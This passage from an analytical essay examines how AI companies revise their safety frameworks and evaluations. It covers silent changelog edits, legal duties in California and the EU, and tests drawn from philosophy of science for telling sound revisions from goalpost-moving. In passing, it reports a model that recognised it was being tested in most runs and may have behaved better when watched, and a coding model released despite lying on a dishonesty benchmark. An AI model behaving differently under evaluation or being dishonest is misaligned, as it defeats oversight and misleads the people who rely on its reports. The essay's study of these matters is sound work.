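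Zhu compares two explanations from the study of organisations. One is structural secrecy, an idea the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed to explain NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. In an organisation of specialists, each group sees its own part of the work and nobody sees how the small departures from the rules add up. Likewise, the people who write a changelog describe the revision theme by theme, as they understood it, and miss individual commitments that changed within each theme. This would explain why companies so often name a class of changes without giving the details, but it gives no reason to expect changelog writers to miss more weakenings than strengthenings.

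The second explanation is decoupling, described by John Meyer and Brian Rowan and by Nils Brunsson, in which organisations show outsiders a formal structure that differs from their actual practice. An organisation that cares about how it appears to outsiders will advertise what it adds and say little about what it loosens, which fits the gap between 70% and 52%.

The evidence for decoupling is limited, because the gap depends almost entirely on partially announced changes. Even a real gap would not show that anyone meant to hide something. Zhu points out that changelog writers may describe new measures in detail and sum up deletions in a line simply because they are keen on the measures they have worked on.

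### How reliable are the figures?

Zhu designed the coding rules and settled the disputed cases, and no other person coded the texts independently. Claude, Anthropic's language model, assisted with the first coding and repeated it three times. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50 entries. The study includes Anthropic's own revisions, which is another reason to want human coders. Zhu has released the materials they would need.

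The coders agreed well about which changes were material and whether they weakened a commitment, but less about how openly the changes were disclosed. When classifying changes as announced, partially announced or silent, the two additional models scored 0.59 and 0.60 for agreement with Zhu's codes, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. Most of the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partially announced.

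The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined 249 disputed entries and reclassified many silent changes as partially announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, so it is safer to quote. Zhu has no comparable figures for other industries, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusually high. None of the companies appears to have published a reply.

### Weakened, silent and unjustified

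Whether a change is drift depends on the reasons for it, which Zhu didn't assess. A weaker commitment can correct a bad one. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls under this pressure. But if a promise to pause tempts a company to underrate its models' capabilities, a weaker promise might lead to more honest assessments. Supporters of the old promise could accept that reason if there were evidence for it. They could also propose keeping the promise and having outsiders make the assessments.

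An announced change may still be unjustified. Meta stated plainly that it would now deploy some models it would previously have withheld. The new text requires strong evidence that Meta's mitigations withstand attacks and reduce the risk to a moderate level. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how good such evidence can be, and the changelog entry doesn't settle that.

People can't examine the reasons for a change they don't know about. Companies may have had excellent reasons for the 118 silent changes, but until they publish those reasons, outsiders have no basis for calling the changes improvements.

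### What the law requires

California's law, in force since 1 January 2026, applies its rules on frameworks to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models above a set amount of computing power. These developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and justify any material modification within thirty days. They must also comply with their frameworks and may not make materially false or misleading statements about doing so, according to AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

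The law doesn't define "material modification", as DLA Piper (2025) notes, so a developer has some room to treat an edit as minor and publish no justification. The state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty, which Gallagher puts at no more than $1 million per violation. She also points out that nothing in the law prevents a company from weakening its commitments, although it must follow whatever text is current.

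The EU's code of practice requires companies that sign it to give more detail about a revision. Zhu reports that they must send each update to the AI Office within five business days, with a changelog stating how and why the framework changed. They must also reassess the framework at least every twelve months, or sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate, according to the law firm Kennedys. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that companies don't have to sign, since they can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. As of August 2025, Meta had declined to sign, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

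There is no sign yet that these duties have made revisions easier to follow. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before California's law took effect and 67% for the five after it, but eight revisions are too few to show whether the law made a difference.

### OpenAI's procedure for revisions

OpenAI has written the legal duties into a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026. The Safety Advisory Group and several senior staff, including the general counsel and the head of preparedness, can propose updates. The legal department oversees the process and determines which updates are required. OpenAI then presents material updates to a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight". Within thirty days of an update, the company publishes the changes and their justifications in a changelog.

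This procedure is clear but has two gaps. OpenAI doesn't define a material update either, and the procedure applies only to the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but this procedure doesn't require the company to publish a changelog when it rewrites that framework. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework did include one.

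The two documents can also differ in substance. OpenAI no longer covers persuasion in the Preparedness Framework, but it lists harmful manipulation as a risk in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, where it calls its approach exploratory. Whether a reader concludes that OpenAI still treats persuasion as a serious risk will depend on which document they read.

Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. Gallagher objects that it is much thinner than the company's voluntary policy and attaches no binding safeguards to its risk tiers. The document includes an itemised changelog covering four versions, but Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers can't check the changes it lists.

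### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. Microsoft, for example, would have to state that it weakened a commitment by moving its reviews from every six months to at least every twelve. A company could also comply by publishing a redline. The EU's AI Office already receives every signatory's updates, so it could calculate silent revision rates without a new law.

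The proposal would work well for honest oversights, since a company that has to go through its framework line by line will notice what it dropped. It would work less well against a company that wanted to obscure a change, because a redline of a complete rewrite would have nearly every line marked, and readers would have to find the important edits themselves. Even in Anthropic's short redline for version 3.1, six of the fifteen blocks of edits were editorial. Zhu recognises this danger and wants regulators to guard against it.

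Someone also has to judge which changes are material enough to list. If the company decides, it can leave out an awkward change as easily as it can now. A regulator could adopt Zhu's six-part test, which would at least give outsiders a definition to use in their arguments.

Zhu argues that current law requires the wrong thing, because a justification explains why a framework changed without listing everything that changed. But a list alone wouldn't be enough to tell improvement from drift, since it contains no reasons. Requiring both would work best, with a reason beside each change. OpenAI's promised changelog could take this form if the company made an entry for every commitment it altered.

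### Who else watches?

The Midas Project, a non-profit, runs a dashboard called Watchtower, where it logs edits to AI companies' policies, including ones the companies didn't announce. Watchtower collects cases but doesn't calculate a rate. ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory* automatically tracks policy changes across 59 AI platforms. Software can detect every edit, but people still have to decide which ones matter. In September, for instance, ConductAtlas (2026) logged that OpenAI had edited the web page for its *Frontier Governance Framework* to replace a link to an article about the Hugging Face incident with one about GPT-6 Astra.

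The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, graded the companies' safety practices in July. It gave none of them a grade above C+ and accused Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts", according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). This agrees with Zhu's overall result, but the accusation fits DeepMind and Meta less well, because both had strengthened most of the commitments they changed that April.

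Some changes of standard don't appear in the text. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a High rating in cybersecurity. Gallagher says this rating should have triggered safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Two outside critics thought the wording was clear. If they are right, OpenAI relaxed its standard without editing the text, and Zhu's method would not detect the change.

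xAI relaxed a rule in practice before it changed the text. In August 2025, it set a limit on dishonesty, under which it wouldn't deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, it released a coding model that had scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. By June 2026, Zhu found, xAI had replaced the numerical limit with a general statement about acceptable risk, and it published no account of the change.

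## How can a particular revision be judged?

We can judge a revision by whether anything supports it besides the new standard itself. Four tests can help: whether the change led to a new prediction that came true, whether it explains why the old standard failed, whether evaluators set the rule for revising the standard before they saw the results, and whether the developer would have accepted the same change if its own model had looked worse as a result. A revision may pass some of these tests and fail others. If it also changes how much risk the developer accepts, it needs a further justification that no measurement can provide.

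### Does the change predict anything new?

In a 1970 essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos tried to distinguish good repairs to a scientific theory from excuses. He accepted that scientists can always save a theory from an awkward result by adding an assumption. If a planet strays from the path that Newton's laws predict, for instance, they can suppose that an unseen planet is pulling on it. Lakatos allowed this if the repaired theory explains whatever the old one got right and makes new predictions, some of which turn out to be correct. He called such changes progressive and the others degenerating. Astronomers can test the assumption of an unseen planet by working out where it should be and looking for it. Molière's doctors, however, only rename the effect when they explain that opium puts people to sleep through its "dormitive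 virtue".

People usually defend a revision to a safety standard with a claim that can be tested, even though the standard itself isn't a theory. In the invented benchmark, model A refuses more single requests, while model B holds out better in long conversations. Supporters of Version 2 believe long conversations are closer to real misuse, so they should expect A to give harmful help more often than B once people use both. Supporters of Version 1 should expect the opposite. If A does give harmful help more often, the revision was progressive.

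Exceptions do badly on this test. xAI released a coding model that lied more often than the company's limit allowed, and argued that the limit didn't apply to coding models. This exception reduced the number of models the limit covered and led to no new prediction.

Lakatos had studied this kind of exception in mathematics. In a solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is supposed to be 2, as it is for a cube (8 − 12 + 6). For a picture frame it is 0 (16 − 32 + 16). A mathematician can save the rule by excluding solids with holes, but a cube with a square hole drilled through it fits the rule (16 − 24 + 10 = 2). So the exclusion rules out some solids that fit the rule, and it doesn't explain why the frame doesn't. xAI's exception likewise gave no reason to think that lying matters less in a coding model, which might lie about whether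 its code works.

The test is often slow. We can see immediately whether a revision makes new predictions, but Lakatos admitted that confirming them could take indefinitely long. The verdict can also be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* describes a paper, written with Lakatos's encouragement, which argued that environmental explanations of differences between groups' IQ scores had become a degenerating research programme. Thirteen years later, researchers learned that people were scoring far higher than their parents and grandparents had. Heredity couldn't explain the rise, and the environmental approach took the lead.

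Evaluators can save some time by using an amendment that Lakatos accepted from his colleague Elie Zahar. Lakatos originally counted only unknown facts as new. But Einstein's general theory of relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for nearly a century, and scientists generally thought this counted in its favour. Zahar proposed that a known fact should count as new if nobody had designed the core of the theory to explain it. By the same reasoning, a developer can check Version 2 against misuse records it already has, as long as the people who wrote Version 2 hadn't used them to write it.

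Even so, a developer may have to decide on a release before there is enough evidence. Paul Feyerabend raised a similar problem for Lakatos. If scientists must abandon degenerating theories, they will lose some that would have recovered. But Lakatos conceded that scientists may keep such theories, so it is unclear what difference it makes to call a theory degenerating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this problem as unsolved. A safety evaluator can partly avoid it by running both versions of the evaluation and holding models to the stricter result until there is enough evidence, though this will delay some models that turn out to be safe.

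### Does it explain why the old standard failed?

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre (1977), in *Epistemological Crises, Dramatic Narrative and the Philosophy of Science*, proposes a test for scientific theories. A successful new theory shows why scientists had to reject or modify the old one, and also why the old one could have "remained credible" until then. MacIntyre introduces the test with the example of a man who believes that his employer values him highly and is then fired. To make sense of this, the man has to understand how he could have been so wrong, and also why his belief had seemed reasonable.

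The evaluators who tested a model in a simulated office can meet both requirements. Their old result may have been misleading because the model recognised the test in 800 of its 1,000 runs and perhaps behaved better in those runs. It had seemed credible because they hadn't yet read the model's reasoning.

MacIntyre also says that a new theory introduces new standards for evaluating the past. Its supporters could then write a flattering history in which every earlier version was an obvious mistake. To guard against this, we should also require that supporters of the old standard could accept the explanation. For example, records of real misuse could persuade them that an old refusal test was too narrow, but lower scores on the new test could not.

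This test catches revisions that don't address the old standard or only describe it as outdated. It can't show that the new standard works, because someone can explain a failure perfectly and still repeat it.

### Did anyone fix the rule in advance?

Karl Popper thought that scientists should decide what would refute a theory before they test it. As Lakatos and Musgrave quote him, "Criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand". Researchers in medicine and psychology now do something similar through preregistration, in which they publish their hypothesis and method of analysis before they collect data.

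Evaluators could preregister their revisions. They might promise to replace a test's tasks once models from three different developers refuse more than 98% of the requests, and to set the new limit by converting the old one with anchor models. This would prevent anyone from choosing a limit to suit a particular model.

Choosing a test after seeing the results can make a dangerous model much more likely to pass, even if every test is a reasonable choice. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of passing each of five tests by luck. If the developer names its test beforehand, the model has a 20% chance of getting through. If the developer runs all five and then argues for one that the model passed, the chance is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, provided the results are independent. The developer may sincerely believe it picked the best test.

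However, a rule set in advance can still be a bad one. OpenAI's clause about rivals states beforehand when the company may weaken its safeguards, and one can still object to the clause. People also can't write a specific rule for a fault they haven't thought of. A rule can also be too rigid. Lakatos noted that astronomers accepted Mercury's orbit as an anomaly 85 years before they accepted it as a refutation of Newton's theory. If they had promised to drop the theory at the first unexplained result, they would have lost the best one they had.

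To handle problems they didn't foresee, evaluators could promise to correct any error they find, whichever models the correction helps, and to publish the old and new figures side by side.

### Would the developer have accepted a worse result?

In a reversal test, we ask whether the developer would have made the same change if the change had made its own model look worse. We can't observe this directly, but we can look for evidence. A developer deserves more trust if it has published corrections that hurt its own models, or if it applies each change to competitors' models too. It would be even better if the people who approve a correction didn't know which models would gain from it.

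A developer can fail this test even if every correction it makes is right. Suppose an automatic scorer marks 100 of a model's 1,000 runs as harmful. The developer's staff reread those 100 transcripts, find that 20 were harmless, and report 80 harmful runs. But nobody reread the other 900, where the scorer had missed 20 harmful runs. The true number was 100, so the corrections made the result less accurate. Staff who were equally willing to find errors in the other direction would also have reread a sample of the 900.

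A revision that fails the reversal test may still be right, but outsiders should want to see the evidence for it rather than rely on the developer's judgement.

### Better measurement or more risk?

All of these tests are about evidence, but a developer deciding on a release also has to decide how sure it needs to be. Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the chance of being wrong when we accept or reject a hypothesis. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid value judgements about this risk, because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis. They have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want to be surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

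Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000 by pointing out that scientists make such choices long before they reach a conclusion, for example when they decide whether a borderline slide of a rat's liver shows a tumour. A safety evaluator does the same when deciding whether a borderline answer counts as harmful.

We can write a simple version of the release decision as a formula. Let p be the probability that releasing the model causes a certain harm, L the loss if it happens, and C the cost of delaying the release. The developer should hold the model back when

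> p × L > C

so the highest probability it should accept is

> p* = C/L

Suppose L is 100 and C is 1, so the limit is 1%. A model with an estimated 3% chance of causing the harm then has to wait. Two things could lead the developer to release it. A more accurate test might show that the probability is really 0.8%, which is below the limit. Or the developer might decide that delay is five times as bad as it had assumed, which raises C to 5 and the limit to 5%. Only the first involves learning something new about the model.

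The developer could have a factual reason to raise C, such as discovering that hospitals need the model more urgently than it thought. But somebody still has to decide how much that benefit counts against a danger to other people. The limit also depends on whose losses they include. If C stays at 1 but the developer counts only 20 of the 100 units of loss, because other people would bear the remaining 80, its limit is also 5%.

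Freese (2026), in *The Threshold Problem*, makes a similar point without the formula. She says that a risk is never just a probability, because it matters who benefits, who suffers if the decision is wrong, and who gets to decide. The person making the calculation may have billions invested in going ahead. So a higher limit needs the consent of the people who bear the risk, or the approval of a body entitled to decide for them, such as a legislature. Better measurement can't replace this, because even if people knew that the risk was exactly 3%, they would still have to decide whether they ought to accept it.

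The formula also assumes that holding the model back prevents the harm. If competitors release similar models, the harm may happen anyway. Let q be the probability that it happens even if the developer waits. The developer should then wait only if (p − q) × L > C. With p at 3% and q at 2.5%, waiting prevents an expected loss of 0.5, which is less than the cost of 1. AI companies argue roughly this way when they cite their rivals, but the result depends heavily on q. If q were 1%, waiting would prevent an expected loss of 2, and the developer should wait.

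A developer can also accidentally change how much risk it accepts if it corrects a measure but leaves the threshold alone. Suppose it has promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours, and its new model measures 28. A correction like METR's then cuts the figure by 20%, to 22.4 hours, so the promise no longer covers the model. If the developer picked 24 hours because models that measured 24 hours had seemed dangerous, it should lower the threshold by 20% too, to 19.2 hours. If it was worried about tasks that really take a person 24 hours, it can keep the threshold.

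### Four revisions compared

The table applies the tests to four of the revisions described earlier.

| | METR's corrected time horizons | OpenAI's move to SWE-bench Pro | DeepMind's dropped "2x" | Anthropic's dropped pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New prediction that came true | Not needed | Partly | No | Not yet |
| Explains the old failure | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Rule fixed in advance | None known | None known | None known | No, it replaced one |
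| Passes the reversal test | Probably | Probably | Unknown | Doubtful |
| Changes the accepted risk | No | No | Unclear | Yes |

METR's case is the clearest. People who trusted the old figures can check the mistake in the calculation for themselves. The error had less effect on earlier models, which may be why nobody noticed it sooner. The correction also made recent progress look less dramatic, although METR's chart is well known for showing rapid progress. The correction predicted nothing new, but it didn't have to, because Lakatos's test is meant for changes that rest on a claim about the world. METR's earlier change of tasks did rest on such a claim, so it has to be judged separately.

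OpenAI's decision to drop SWE-bench Verified was an improvement, but its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro had less support because it implied that the new benchmark would be sounder. As far as OpenAI's checks could show, the new benchmark was sounder on leaks, but the later audit did not show that it was sounder on faulty tests. On the reversal test, it counts in OpenAI's favour that its evidence against the old benchmark included leaks to one of its own models, and that it later withdrew its recommendation.

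DeepMind gave no separate reason for removing the figure, so there is little public evidence to judge the change by. Whether DeepMind gained from it depends on how much its models were speeding up research in September 2025. If the speed-up was 1.1-fold, the removal made little practical difference, but if it was 1.9-fold, DeepMind may have avoided an awkward announcement. DeepMind could largely settle this by publishing its estimate from that month. Until it explains the removal, the change counts as drift, even if the people who made it had a good reason.

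Anthropic's case is the most mixed. Its promise to pause was itself a rule set in advance for a situation in which stopping would hurt the company. Supporters of the promise could accept that the biology tests no longer gave clear answers and still reject this as a reason to drop the pause. On the reversal test, the change left Anthropic freer to continue, and no one can tell whether it would have found the same arguments convincing if they had required it to stop.

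The argument about rivals at least predicts that if Anthropic slows down, other companies will use the time to get ahead and Anthropic will lose influence over how they behave. The recent delay to Anthropic's next model gives outsiders a limited way to check this, though rivals may have slowed down for their own reasons, and influence is hard to measure.

Even if the predictions came true, they would support only part of the decision. They would show that q is close to p, or that C is high, but not that the people who could be harmed accept the remaining risk. Anthropic made the decision without asking those people. A law like the one Amodei now proposes would give them a say through their representatives.

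### Are the tests themselves open to dispute?

One can object that these tests are also standards, which people can reject like any others. Philosophers of science had the same difficulty choosing between theories of what makes science rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the problem as how to choose without circularity, and adds that the disagreements left people wondering whether a general theory exists. Lakatos proposed preferring the theory that counts more of the best science as rational. This won't persuade someone who disagrees about which science was best, and it might lead us to approve of whatever scientists do.

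No test can satisfy every possible sceptic, because the regress of justification has no agreed end. But a test only has to be acceptable to the people disputing a particular revision, and most of them already rely on tests like these. A critic who accuses a company of moving the goalposts is complaining that it changed its rule after seeing the result. A company that says its old threshold was ambiguous is trying to explain why the old standard failed.

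We can also apply the tests to one another, since Zahar's amendment was itself a revision to Lakatos's test. The amendment explains the old version's failure well, because the old version gave Einstein no credit for Mercury's orbit, which many people who otherwise agreed with Lakatos would have found absurd. The successful predictions that Lakatos had admired still count. The amendment does less well on the reversal test, because Lakatos and Zahar went on to use it to argue that Copernicus's theory had rightly replaced Ptolemy's, a conclusion they may have wanted from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that some people might find the amendment suspiciously ad hoc, but considers it an improvement. We can reach the same verdict with these tests without treating any of them as beyond question.

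### Do the tests favour whatever came first?

A second objection is that the tests put the burden of proof on the new standard. The old one stays in place until someone makes a case against it, even if it was never well justified.

People tend to favour what they already have. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) cites a survey of California electricity customers. Of those with a very reliable supply, 60.2% preferred to keep it, and 5.7% wanted the cheaper but less reliable service that a second group had. In the second group, 58.3% preferred to keep their service, and only 5.8% wanted the more reliable one. It is hard to believe that the two groups had such different tastes and that each happened to have the service it liked already.

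Bostrom and Ord's test for this bias is also called a reversal test, but it works differently from the one above. They ask anyone who opposes increasing a quantity whether decreasing it would be better. Someone who rejects both changes has to explain why the present value is the best one. Suppose a developer requires its models to refuse 90% of harmful requests, and objects to both 85% and 95%. It might have evidence that 90% strikes the right balance between safety and usefulness. If it doesn't, it may favor 90% only because that is the current requirement.

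The developer could answer that any change would be disruptive, because it could no longer compare new models directly with old ones. Bostrom and Ord accept that such disruption can justify leaving things as they are, and give the example of the United States and the metric system. They use a thought experiment to keep people from exaggerating the disruption. A chemical in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, so people take a gene therapy that permanently raises it by the same amount. Years later the chemical starts to disappear, and everyone will become more intelligent than before. It would be absurd to add poison to the water to prevent this, even though people would have to make the same adjustments as if they had chosen to become more intelligent.

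The developer can also ask itself whether it would go back to a 90% pass mark if a software error had raised the mark to 95% a year ago and everyone had adapted. If it wouldn't, its case against 95% rests only on the disruption of switching, which would happen just once.

This method works best for small changes to something that varies by degrees, like a pass mark. It is less useful for a promise to pause, which a company either keeps or drops. We can apply the original four tests to an old standard as well as a new one. We can ask the old standard's supporters what it still predicts correctly, and whether a developer is keeping it only because the developer's own models do well on it. An evaluator who learns that the strongest models have seen some of the answers in SWE-bench Verified would need a better reason than continuity to keep using it to compare them.

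It is fair to treat published commitments differently from benchmarks because other people make plans around a promise. Relying on a company's promise to pause, a regulator may have put off writing a rule, or an engineer may have turned down another job to work there. If the company then withdraws the promise, it owes those people an explanation even if its new policy is just as safe, and they can reasonably expect it to justify the change before it takes effect.
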